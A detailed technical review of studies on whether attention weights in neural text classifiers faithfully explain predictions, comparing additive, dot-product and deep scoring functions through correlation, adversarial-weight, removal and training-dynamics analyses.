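Wen and colleagues conclude that additive and deep attention are probably better at "preserving the information between the hidden states and the model output". The correlation only measures whether two rankings agree. A layer can rank its inputs badly without losing any information, so the correlation doesn't show how much information gets through the attention layer, although the quoted wording sounds like a claim about that.

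The output layer receives only the context vector $c$, so $c$ always contains everything that determines the model's output. Finding what the weighted average loses therefore requires comparing $c$ with the correct label. Suppose a text has two tokens. The first token's representation is 1 if the correct label is positive and −1 if it is negative, so it contains the full bit of information about the label. The second token's representation is unrelated to the label.

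| Weights | Second representation | Possible values of $c$ | Ranking | Information about the label in $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | always 0 | 0.1, −0.1 | wrong | 1 bit |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.5 or −1.5 at random | 1.2, 0, −1.2 | right | 0.5 bits |

In the first row, the informative token has the smaller weight, but the sign of $c$ still gives the label every time. In the second row, the informative token has the larger weight, but in half of all texts the second token cancels it out, so $c$ is 0 for both labels.

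Trained models behave like the first row. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) trained a model on inputs of nine small photographs, exactly one of which showed a car, a plane or a bird. The task was to identify which of the three it showed. The model's scoring function was a deep convolutional network, and the attention layer averaged the photographs themselves. The model answered correctly in 95.0% of cases but gave the relevant photograph the largest weight in only 79.8%. When the layer averaged hidden representations instead, accuracy hardly changed and that share rose to 86.2%.

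Pandey and colleagues also constructed cases with points in a plane, where the cause of a wrong ranking is easier to see. In one, no linear score could separate the relevant points from the irrelevant ones. The trained model was 100% accurate but ranked the relevant point first only about 67% of the time. In another, a linear score could have ranked every relevant point first, but training found a different solution with the same accuracy and about the same share of correct rankings. A misleading ranking can therefore come from training as well as from a scoring function that is too inflexible.

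### Sharp weights can raise the correlation by themselves

The measure favors sharp weights because a token with nearly all the weight largely determines the output. Suppose every token's representation is 1 or −1 at random, and the classifier predicts "positive" whenever $c$ is above zero. If one token has a weight of 0.9, the sign of $c$ always matches that token's sign. Its representation then contains one full bit of information about the output and the others contain none, so the top group scores as the most informative. This would happen even if the scoring function chose the top token at random and the classifier did no better than guessing.

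A high correlation can therefore be evidence that the heavily weighted representations drove the output, which bears on faithfulness, but not that the scoring function found the tokens that matter for the task. Accuracy figures would help distinguish the two, but Wen and colleagues list them only for the BiLSTM with additive attention, where they range from 0.57 on the hardest question-answering task to 0.98 on the easiest. Readers therefore can't check whether the dot-product models with low correlations were also less accurate.

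The weighting of the Kendall correlation adds to the advantage. Suppose a scoring function ranks the most informative of four groups first but puts the other three in reverse order. If the average weights are 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the correlation is 0.93, because the order of the last three hardly counts. If the four weights are nearly equal, it is about 0. Two scoring functions that make the same ranking errors could therefore get very different correlations. Wen and colleagues noticed that models with low correlations tended to have more uniform weights, so the dot product's lower correlation may come partly from its flatter weights.

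### Fixed weights and fixed representations

A high correlation could arise because the scoring function learns to find informative representations, or because the encoder learns to put information where the weights are already large. Wen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in two experiments on the BiLSTM with additive attention. In one, they fixed the attention weights and trained the encoder and output layer from scratch. In the other, they froze the hidden representations and trained a new scoring function on them. The table shows the change in correlation relative to normal training and the results of an adversarial test on the classification datasets.

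| Dataset | Test texts | Weights fixed | Representations fixed | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentences (SST) | 1,725 | −0.71 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Film reviews, full (IMDB) | 4,356 | −0.16 | +0.01 | −0.08 |
| World or business news | 3,800 | −0.75 | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| Drug reactions in tweets | 4,123 | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 334 | −1.32 | +0.07 | −0.09 |
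| Hospital records, anemia | 1,262 | −0.97 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 1,614 | −1.23 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Questions, one supporting fact | 1,000 | −1.70 | +0.02 | |
| Questions, two supporting facts | 1,000 | −1.22 | +0.06 | |
| Questions, three supporting facts | 1,000 | −0.66 | 0.00 | |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 9,824 | −0.07 | +0.05 | |

With frozen representations, the new scoring function did as well as the original or slightly better. With fixed weights, the correlation fell on every dataset. On four of them it fell by more than 1, which means it turned negative, since a correlation can't exceed 1. Wen and colleagues conclude that additive attention actively learns to give more weight to the more informative representations.

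The frozen-representation result fits the order of learning that Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) report in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*. They found that a translation model first learns which input words go with which output words, while its attention weights are still nearly uniform. It then learns to attend to the input words it can already translate. A scoring function trained on frozen representations starts with the first step already done.

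The fixed-weight result is harder to interpret. Training changes heavily weighted representations fastest, so it should make them more informative about the output. Something like this may have happened on SNLI, where the correlation hardly fell. The paper is also unclear about whether the weights were equal. It describes a search for informative representations at "positions with high attention scores", which implies unequal weights, but later describes the weights as "forced to a constant". If all the weights were equal, ranking them would be arbitrary, and we could learn little about the encoder from the lower correlation.

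Neither experiment tests whether additive attention is better than the other functions at giving the largest weights to the most informative representations, because both used only additive attention. The frozen representations were also learned with an additive scorer and may have suited it. A more informative experiment would train a linear scorer on representations from an additive model, and an additive scorer on representations from a linear one. If the linear scorer did worse on both sets, the likely cause would be the scoring function. If the two scorers produced similar correlations on each set, the likely cause would be the encoder's training.

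### The adversarial test

The last column of the table comes from a test that Wiegreffe and Pinter designed. Wen and colleagues trained a second model to reproduce the first model's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the first's. On the seven classification datasets, the second model's accuracy was close to the first's, and its correlation between weights and information was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower. Wen and colleagues take this to mean that the link between the two is robust.

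On the news dataset, the two models had the same accuracy and almost identical outputs, but their weights differed by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.664, close to the maximum of 0.693 (using natural logarithms). Two models that each put more than 99% of the weight on a different word would have a divergence of about 0.664. The two models' correlations were also close to each other, so correlation gives a reader no reason to trust one heatmap over the other.

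Because of the BiLSTM, if the word "dull" decides a verdict, one model can predict the verdict from the representation of "dull" and another can predict it from the representation of "film". Each model puts its largest weight on a representation that is informative within that model, so the correlation can't identify which words of the text the prediction depends on.

Wen and colleagues also tried the test on question answering and inference, but the procedure failed to produce different weights on those tasks. An experiment by Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, may explain why. They replaced the learned weights of an additive model with equal weights during both training and testing. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points on four classification datasets, but by 27 to 48 points on six tasks involving two texts.

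On SNLI, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three classes. In the models that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the second text affects the output only through the attention weights, so equal weights remove its effect entirely. Large changes to the weights in such a model therefore change the predictions. Yet Wen's correlations are highest in single-text classification, where the weights can change a lot without changing the predictions.

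### How reliable are the information estimates?

Estimates of mutual information from small samples tend to be too high. As *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains, the estimate can't be negative, so random noise produces a positive value even when the true value is zero. The Miller–Madow formula, which *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making* uses to correct data from psychology experiments, puts the excess at about

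$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

for $N$ samples of two variables with $a$ and $b$ possible values.

The 20 Newsgroups test set has 334 texts. Fifty clusters of representations and five clusters of outputs make 250 possible combinations, which leaves about 1.3 texts for each. The formula gives an excess of about 0.42 bits, but it is only a rough guide with so few texts. For SNLI, with 9,824 texts and three classes, the excess is only about 0.03 bits even with 200 clusters of representations.

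If the excess were the same in every group, it would not change the ranking. But random errors can change the order of groups whose true values are close, and the excess grows with the number of clusters. With 100 clusters instead of 50, the excess would be about 0.86 bits on 20 Newsgroups. Wen and colleagues chose the number of clusters so that each had at least two members, and they do not describe any correction for bias. If the number of clusters varied between ranks, the correlation could partly reflect that variation.

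Other researchers have clustered far more data. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) used 5 million token occurrences and 10,000 clusters in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, whose method Wen's follows. They still warned that such estimates are difficult to make from finite samples, and they checked their conclusions with a different method. *How does Architecture Influence the Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?* (2024) used 6.94 million tokens and 2,000 clusters.

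A more basic difficulty would remain even with a larger test set. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) points out that a network without randomness almost always gives different inputs different representations. In a BiLSTM, each hidden representation depends on the whole text, so in principle any one of them identifies the text and therefore the output. The exact mutual information would then be the same at every rank, so it could not correlate with rank.

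Clustering creates differences between ranks by treating nearby vectors as identical. The result depends on how coarse the clusters are, and if they are very coarse, most vectors fall into the same cluster and the estimate is close to zero. Clustering can also miss information that lies along a direction in which the vectors vary little. The estimates therefore measure how well the main groupings of the vectors match the output. This is reasonable to measure, since a simple output layer can easily use such groupings, but it is narrower than "information" suggests.

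### Which dot product did the study test?

On the seven classification datasets, Wen and colleagues' "dot" condition is the linear pooling score, without a query or scaling. This score has difficulty ranking both praise and criticism above neutral words, which could explain some of the low correlations, especially on sentiment. This difficulty doesn't obviously explain all of them, because the dot product also did worse on the other kinds of task.

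The remaining four datasets have a query. Their score is the scaled inner product of the query and the hidden representation. It lacks the learned matrices that the other two functions and Transformers use, so only the encoders can make the two texts comparable. None of the eleven datasets therefore tests the Transformer formula, and the average of 0.45 covers a linear score and a parameter-free inner product.

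### From hidden representations to words

Wen and colleagues state as a limitation that they connect the output to the hidden representations but not to the input words. A heatmap printed over a text needs both connections.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, studied how hidden representations relate to input words in BiLSTM classifiers with additive and dot-product attention. They argue that classification training does not reward the encoder for keeping information about each input word, so a word's hidden representation becomes less related to the word. To measure this, they clustered up to a million occurrences of 1,000 words, both as embeddings and as hidden representations, and estimated the mutual information between the two. Their remedies include a penalty on the distance between a word's embedding and its hidden representation, and an extra training task in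 which the model predicts masked words. They conclude that such a word-level objective makes attention more credible as a faithful explanation.

Encoding each item separately also avoids the problem, because each weight can then refer only to one item. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez, 2022) did this with additive attention on artificial datasets where the relevant items were known. Each input was a set of 250 items, such as images of handwritten digits. In the simplest task, the model had to decide whether the set contained a 3. In harder versions, the answer depended on whether the set contained a 3 and a 9, or only one of them. Similar tasks used random vectors and measurements of tumour cells.

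Each model's score was the chance that a randomly chosen relevant item had a larger weight than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Random weights would score 0.5. The averages on the nine tasks ranged from 0.59 to 0.84, so the weights were usually informative but far from perfect.

The scores also varied greatly between training runs. In the simplest task with random vectors, every model with one of the five best configurations reached 100% accuracy on the validation data, yet for one configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 0.74 on the score for finding relevant items. Validation accuracy therefore could not be used to identify the models with misleading weights. Haab and colleagues eliminated the misleading cases in seven of the nine tasks by combining the weights of 20 models with several configurations.

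In Wen's experiments, by contrast, changing the random seed altered the correlation for the BiLSTM with additive attention by only 0.02 on average. The two findings are compatible because Haab's score depends on which items are truly relevant to the task, whereas Wen's correlation depends on the model's own output. Several runs can highlight different parts of the input and still get similar correlations if each puts its largest weights on whatever drives its own output.

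## Does removing the most attended words change the prediction more under additive attention?

If a classifier relies on the word "dull", deleting "dull" should change its prediction more than deleting a word it doesn't use. Deleting words tests a heatmap more directly than the correlations of Wen and colleagues, because it measures how the model's output changes without them. Chrysostomou and Aletras ran such a test with two scoring functions, and additive attention did better. Deleting the most attended word changed 8.4% of predictions under additive attention and 5.4% under dot-product attention.

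Removal tests became common after a 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions. Most of the evidence on both sides came from additive attention.

### Do the weights agree with other measures of importance?

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

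To test the first expectation, they compared attention with two other measures. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with a word's input vector. Leave-one-out is the change in the output when a word is deleted. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by each measure, then calculated the ordinary Kendall correlation between the rankings. On the classification datasets, the average correlation between attention and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47 with a BiLSTM, and between 0.65 and 0.81 with an encoder that processes each word separately.

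Some of this difference comes from the calculation itself, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients. If the encoder processes each word separately, a word's input vector $x_t$ then affects the output only through its own hidden representation:

$$\frac{\partial (\theta \cdot c)}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t\, \frac{\partial (\theta \cdot h_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

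The gradient contains the attention weight as a factor, so a word with a tiny weight will usually have a tiny gradient. In a BiLSTM, each word also affects the hidden representations of other words, so its gradient also depends on the weights on those representations.

A low correlation between two measures doesn't show which one is wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth, but on nearly every dataset those two correlated more strongly with each other than with a BiLSTM's attention weights.

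They also tried scaled dot-product attention and describe its results as comparable, but the figures they discuss are all for additive attention. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still cites them for the view that the two functions give comparable results.

### Can different weights give the same prediction?

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace took trained models and shuffled each text's attention weights among its words. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01.

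In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, the model rated a film review 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. The original heatmap highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. However, shuffling often changed predictions a lot for hospital records of patients with diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records, such as "diabetic", are almost enough to determine the label.

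Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. The search had set the weights for each text separately, without the scoring function that normally computes them. The average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one of several possible explanations.

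Their alternative was to train a single adversary model for all texts, which Wen and colleagues later reused. How far the weights could move without lowering F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, depended on the dataset. On the diabetes records, an adversary matched the original model's F1 of 0.775 with weights at an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41 from the original weights. At a divergence of 0.65, F1 fell to 0.69. On single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset), F1 fell only from 0.83 to 0.81 at the same divergence.

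Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether these tasks need attention. When they trained models with equal weights on all words, F1 fell by 0.07 on the diabetes records but by less than 0.01 on SST and two news datasets. They dropped the news datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Chrysostomou and Aletras later used SST and one of these news datasets, AG News, so the learned weights may contribute little to accuracy on two of their five datasets.

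Another experiment asked whether the weights are useful outside the model that learned them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word separately and imposed weights from various sources on it. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
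| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both film review datasets, so the original weights evidently contain information that the adversary's lack. But the LSTM computes its weights after reading the whole text, so they could help partly because they carry information from context, which wouldn't show which words the LSTM relied on.

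Wiegreffe and Pinter used only additive attention. They concluded that Jain and Wallace had not disproved that attention is useful for explanation, but that their own adversarial models should worry anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation.

### Removing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of substituting alternative ones. They took trained classifiers with additive attention, set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed, which is called a decision flip. Their four datasets had five or ten classes and consisted of reviews and questions posted online.

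Some of their models attend to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. With a recurrent encoder, removing only the sentence with the largest weight flipped the decision in 9% to 14% of documents. In most of these cases, removing a random other sentence did not flip it. In fewer than 3% of documents, removing the random sentence flipped the decision but removing the one with the largest weight did not. The largest weight therefore gave some information about which sentence affected the decision, but in 84% to 90% of documents neither removal flipped it.

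Removing a word can leave the decision unchanged even if the explanation is faithful. In "a dull dated film", "dull" may have caused the negative prediction, but "dated" is enough to support it once "dull" is gone. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one after another until the decision flipped. If a ranking is good, few removals should be enough to flip it. They compared removing items in order of attention weight, gradient, and weight times gradient, and in random order.

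The gradient here is the rate at which the output for the predicted class rises with an item's attention weight. With a linear output layer, it is proportional to $\theta \cdot h_t$, so weight times gradient ranks the items by their contribution to the prediction. In the earlier example, "film" contributed more than "dull" despite its smaller weight, so removing items in this order would start with "film".

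Removing items in order of attention weight often flipped the decision in fewer removals than random order did, but ordering by the gradient alone usually took fewer still. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the weight order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. But in 14 of all 24 models, including those without an encoder, removing only the top item by weight flipped the decision more often than removing only the top item by gradient.

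The number of removals needed to change the decision also depended on the encoder. Models with a recurrent encoder often kept their decision until most of the text had been removed. Models with a convolutional encoder changed theirs after fewer removals, and models without an encoder after fewer still. Without an encoder, ranking words by weight worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. Serrano and Smith suggest that a recurrent encoder spreads the information from a few words across many hidden representations.

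Random removals also tended to flip the decisions of models without an encoder sooner. Quick flips can therefore mean that the weights rank the words well or that the model's decisions are easy to change. The same ambiguity arises when comparing scoring functions. Serrano and Smith left that comparison to others but noted that scaled dot-product attention might behave differently.

### Additive against dot-product attention

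Chrysostomou and Aletras trained classifiers with both functions, pairing each function with five encoders: two recurrent networks (an LSTM and a GRU), a convolutional network, a multilayer perceptron and BERT. In the BERT models, they tested an attention layer on top of BERT, so the results don't concern BERT's internal attention. The five datasets were SST, IMDB film reviews, tweets about drug reactions, AG News and hospital records of patients with anemia.

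They deleted words from the input and ran the whole model again on the shortened text, whereas Serrano and Smith only removed weights. The averages over all encoders and datasets were:

| Words ranked by | Flips after deleting the top word, additive | Flips after deleting the top word, dot product | Fraction deleted before a flip, additive | Fraction deleted before a flip, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
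| Weight | 8.4% | 5.4% | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Gradient | 8.2% | 6.9% | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Weight times gradient | 11.7% | 8.2% | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Additive attention does better in every row, on both the number of flips and the fraction of words deleted. Its lead in the fraction deleted is largest, at 0.16, when the ranking uses only the weights, as an ordinary heatmap does. Neither function does well in absolute terms. Even under additive attention, more than 90% of decisions stay the same when the most attended word is removed, and an explanation that covers 44% of a text is long.

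Chrysostomou and Aletras write the additive score as $q^\top \tanh(W h_t)$, without offsets. This version has the same problem with praise and criticism as the dot product, so the additive score's flexibility isn't an obvious reason for its lead.

### Are additive models just easier to flip?

Low-confidence predictions will flip after fewer deletions, whatever order the words are removed in. The additive models were less accurate in some settings, such as with the multilayer perceptron on the drug-reaction tweets, where their F1 was 0.68, against 0.74 for the dot product. But they were usually slightly more accurate on the hospital records, and both functions average 0.84 over all 25 combinations of encoder and dataset.

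A better check is to rank the words by methods that don't use attention weights. Chrysostomou and Aletras report the fraction deleted for three such methods on the same models, as a baseline for their own method. Word omission ranks each word by how much the probability of the predicted class drops when that word is deleted. This is the leave-one-out measure again, which You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, call intuitive but computationally prohibitive. The other two methods multiply the input by its gradient, or add up gradients along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. Averaging the published figures over the 25 combinations gives:

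| Words ranked by | Additive | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Word omission | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Input times gradient | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Attention weight | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Under the first three methods, predictions from additive models are slightly harder to flip than those from dot-product models. Predictions from the less accurate additive models for tweets are much harder to flip, with a fraction of 0.71 by word omission against 0.49 for the dot product. Only about one tweet in eight in that dataset reports a drug reaction, so a weak classifier may predict "no reaction" most of the time and rarely change its prediction when words are removed.

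This makes it unlikely that the advantage of additive attention comes from models whose predictions flip easily. Ranking words by weight is almost as good as ranking them by word omission in additive models but much worse in dot-product models, so the difference seems to lie in how the weights order the words. Sharper weights don't improve the result by themselves, as they can with Wen's correlation, because this test uses only the order. Sharpness during training could still affect which words rank highest.

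The main comparison doesn't include removing words in random order, so it is unclear whether the dot product's 0.60 is better than chance. The main results for ranking by weight also don't compare the two functions separately for each encoder or dataset, so a few combinations of encoder and dataset could account for much of the gap.

### What deletion does to a text

Deleting words produces texts unlike any in the training data. If a classifier's decision flips when a review is cut to "a film", the cause could be the loss of "dull" and "dated" or the unfamiliarity of the remaining text. The problem gets worse as more words are deleted, and with fractions of 0.44 and 0.60, many texts had lost about half their words before the decision flipped.

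Serrano and Smith removed attention weights after the encoder had read the whole text, so the encoder never had to process broken sentences. They rescaled the remaining weights because the context vector would otherwise shrink towards zero, which never happens in training. But unlike deleting words from the input, their method tests the importance of hidden representations rather than words.

Unnatural inputs would favour additive attention only if they disturbed additive models more. The similar results for word omission and the two gradient methods suggest that they don't, at least on average. However, each ranking deletes different words, and some deletions may leave less natural text than others.

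No standard test settles such questions. In their survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, whose current version covers work up to 2025, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) judge that methods for evaluating explanations are not yet mature.

### The encoder matters at least as much

The averages of Chrysostomou and Aletras for each encoder, over both scoring functions, show a gap as large as the one between the functions:

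| Encoder | Flips after deleting the top word by weight | Fraction deleted, by weight | Fraction deleted, by weight times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 8.0% | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Convolutional network | 9.3% | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| LSTM | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| GRU | 6.2% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| BERT | 4.8% | 0.59 | 0.52 |

When words are ranked by weight, the best and worst encoders differ by 0.18, and the best and worst scoring functions differ by 0.16. When words are ranked by weight times gradient, the difference is 0.35 for encoders and 0.09 for scoring functions. The encoders that mix in the most context do worst. This agrees with Serrano and Smith's findings and with the higher correlations that Jain and Wallace got from an encoder that processes each word separately.

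Some of the difference between encoders comes from how easily their predictions flip. When words are ranked by omission, the multilayer perceptron and BERT need similar fractions of the words removed before their predictions flip, 0.36 and 0.44 on average. Ranking by integrated gradients widens the gap, to 0.22 and 0.55. The size of the encoder effect therefore depends heavily on the ranking method, while the differences between scoring functions in the same check are small and depend on it much less.

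The dataset matters even more. When words are deleted in order of attention weight, the fraction that must be deleted to flip the prediction ranges from 0.28 on the hospital records to 0.88 on the tweets. Predictions on the tweets may be so hard to flip because deleting words can easily remove evidence of a drug reaction but can hardly create it in a tweet that has none.

The fractions also correspond to very different numbers of words. The average SST sentence has 20 words, so its fraction of 0.45 means about nine deleted words. The average hospital record has 2,180, so 0.28 means about 600. A reader could look over nine highlighted words, but a heatmap that highlighted 600 would be of little use even if it were faithful.

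### Adding a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras designed a remedy for the mixing of context, called task scaling. It gives every word in the vocabulary a learned score $s$ that doesn't depend on the surrounding text, and multiplies the word's attention weight by it:

$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t\, s_t\, h_t$$

In the simplest version, the model learns one number per word, multiplies the word's embedding by it and adds up the components to get $s_t$. Accuracy hardly changes. The fractions deleted before a flip, without and with task scaling, were:

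| Words ranked by | Additive, without | Additive, with | Dot product, without | Dot product, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Weight times gradient | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

When words are ranked by weight times gradient, both functions improve by about half, and the gap between them falls from 0.09 to 0.04. The functions improve much less when words are ranked by weight alone, and the gap is still 0.13. Deleting only the top word by weight flips fewer predictions than before, 7.3% for additive attention and 4.3% for the dot product.

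This is because a word's effective weight with task scaling is $\alpha_t s_t$, so $\alpha_t` alone leaves out the factor $s_t$. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ contains $s_t$, so multiplying $\alpha_t$ by that gradient accounts for the word's whole contribution. An ordinary heatmap of attention weights would miss most of the benefit of task scaling.

Most of the remaining gap comes from BERT. With task scaling and ranking by weight times gradient, the average fraction for BERT is 0.23 under additive attention and 0.38 under the dot product. For the other four encoders, the averages are 0.16 and 0.18. So for most encoders, a change that weakens the influence of context can nearly remove the difference between the scoring functions, if the ranking uses more than the weights.

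### Deep attention

Chrysostomou and Aletras, Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter all left out deep attention, and there appears to be no published removal test that includes it. The correlations that Wen and colleagues found for deep attention don't show what happens when a word is deleted. A comparable test would require training deep scorers with the same encoders and datasets. It would also need to compare their rankings with random and word-omission rankings, to distinguish good rankings from decisions that flip easily.

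## Does the scoring function matter, or the scale and sharpness it produces?

When Chrysostomou and Aletras compared additive and dot-product attention, they divided the dot-product scores by the square root of the size of the hidden representation but did not divide the additive scores. These are the usual formulas, but the models therefore differed in scale as well as in scoring function. Either difference could explain why additive attention did better in the removal tests. Training can undo the division, but the constant still affects how training proceeds, and in a simple classifier it can determine which words end up with the highest scores.

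### Polarity scores and attention scores

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, analysed a classifier with two classes and no encoder, so each hidden representation is just the word's embedding $x$. An attention vector $w$ and an output vector $\theta$ each give the word a score:

$$a = \frac{w \cdot x}{\lambda} \quad \text{(attention score)} \qquad\qquad p = \theta \cdot x \quad \text{(polarity score)}$$

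The scaling factor $\lambda$ is a constant, usually $\sqrt{d}$. The output for a text is the weighted average of its polarity scores, $s = \sum_t \alpha_t p_t$, and the classifier labels the text positive if $s$ is above zero.

Both of a word's scores are the same in every text, whereas its attention weight also depends on the other words in the text. In the three-word text "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, but "progress" got the largest weight because its score was the least negative. Sun and Lu therefore consider attention scores a better guide than weights to how important a word is across the dataset.

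Positive words appear mainly in positive texts, negative words mainly in negative texts, and neutral words about equally in both. For a heatmap to be readable, positive and negative words should both have higher attention scores than neutral words.

### How training moves the attention scores

Let $y$ be the correct label of a text, +1 or −1, and let $\beta$ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. For each word, Sun and Lu's analysis uses two sums over all its occurrences in the $m$ training texts:

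$$\pi = \frac{1}{m}\sum y\,\beta\,\alpha \qquad\qquad \rho = \frac{1}{m}\sum y\,\beta\,\alpha\,(p - s)$$

The sum $\pi$ is positive for positive words, negative for negative words and close to zero for neutral ones. The sum $\rho$ is positive for both positive and negative words. This is because a positive word usually has a higher polarity score than the positive text around it, and a negative word usually has a lower score than the negative text around it. In the negative case, multiplying the difference by the label $y = -1$ makes it positive.

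Under gradient descent, a word's attention score then changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{d\tau} = \frac{w\cdot\theta}{\lambda}\,\pi \;+\; \frac{\|w\|^2}{\lambda^2}\,\rho \;+\; F,$$

where $F$ comes from changes in $w$ itself. Sun and Lu argue that $F$ starts near zero and later tends to raise the scores of positive and negative words.

The $\rho$ term raises the scores of positive and negative words alike, as desired. The $\pi$ term is a side effect of learning polarity. Training makes a positive word more positive by moving its embedding along $\theta$, which also raises the word's attention score if $w\cdot\theta$ is positive. A negative word's embedding moves the opposite way, so its attention score falls. If $w\cdot\theta$ is negative, both effects on the attention scores are reversed.

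The scaling factor determines which effect is stronger, because the side effect shrinks with $\lambda$ and the desired effect with $\lambda^2$. Suppose $\|w\|^2 = 1$ and $w\cdot\theta = -0.05$, with $\pi$ at 1 for a positive word and −1 for a negative word, and $\rho$ at 1 for both. Leaving out $F$, and with both sums at zero for neutral words, the scores change at these rates:

| $\lambda$ | Positive word | Neutral word | Negative word |
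|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0050 | 0 | 0.0150 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | −0.0004 | 0 | 0.0006 |

With a scaling factor of 10, the attention scores of both the positive and negative words rise above that of the neutral word. With a factor of 100, all the scores change more slowly, and the positive word's score falls below the neutral word's.

Sun and Lu treat $\rho$ as close to zero for neutral words. If a neutral word has a polarity score of zero and the text is correctly classified, $y(p - s)$ is $-|s|$, so $\rho$ should be somewhat negative. A negative $\rho$ would strengthen their conclusion about moderate scaling factors, because it lowers the attention scores of neutral words.

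A very small factor $\lambda$ causes a different problem. The rate of change of the polarity score contains the term $(w\cdot\theta/\lambda)\,\rho$, which has the same sign for positive and negative words, so a small $\lambda$ can push both kinds of word towards the same label. $\lambda$ should therefore be neither very small nor very large, unless $w\cdot\theta$ stays near zero. If $w$ and $\theta$ are perpendicular, an embedding can store the sign of a word's sentiment along $\theta$ and its strength along $w$, which avoids the limit on linear scores.

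### Similar accuracy with different rankings

Sun and Lu trained their classifiers on SST, full film reviews, and two sets of newsgroup posts, one with three classes. They initialized the 100-dimensional embeddings with small random values. To check the analysis, they counted a word as positive if it appeared more than five times in positive texts and more than three times as often in positive texts as in negative ones, and they reversed the rule for negative words.

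With a scaling factor of 10 ($\sqrt{d}$ here), the results fit the analysis on all three two-class datasets. Positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral words. Because the scorer was linear, training must have found embeddings that let it score both highly. On SST, positive words scored somewhat lower than negative ones.

At a factor of 100, positive words on SST scored below neutral words as well as negative ones. Both patterns are what a negative $w\cdot\theta$ would produce. The accuracy on SST, in percent, hardly shows the change:

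| $\lambda$ | Dot product, no encoder | Additive, no encoder | Dot product, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 62.8 | 79.8 |
| 1 | 74.4 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 80.3 | 81.7 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 81.4 |

With dot-product attention and no encoder, accuracy is 82.2% at a factor of 10 and 81.2% at 100. The test set has 1,821 sentences, so the difference is about 18 sentences, roughly what chance alone could produce. Sun and Lu report results from one random starting point per model.

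The model stays accurate with a scaling factor of 100 because it no longer depends on attention. The plotted attention scores lie roughly between −0.05 and 0.1, so no word gets more than about 1.2 times the weight of another, and the layer computes almost a plain average. The polarity scores make up for this by reaching about ±20, compared with ±10 at the smaller factor, so a few strongly polar words can still decide the average.

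The same flattening occurs in medical imaging. *ASMIL* (2026), which classifies microscope slides divided into thousands of tiles, reports that a high softmax temperature gave the tiles nearly indistinguishable weights, which compromised interpretability. Raising the temperature of a finished model would leave the ranking of the tiles intact. But Sun and Lu used the larger factor throughout training, and it changed the ranking as well as the sharpness.

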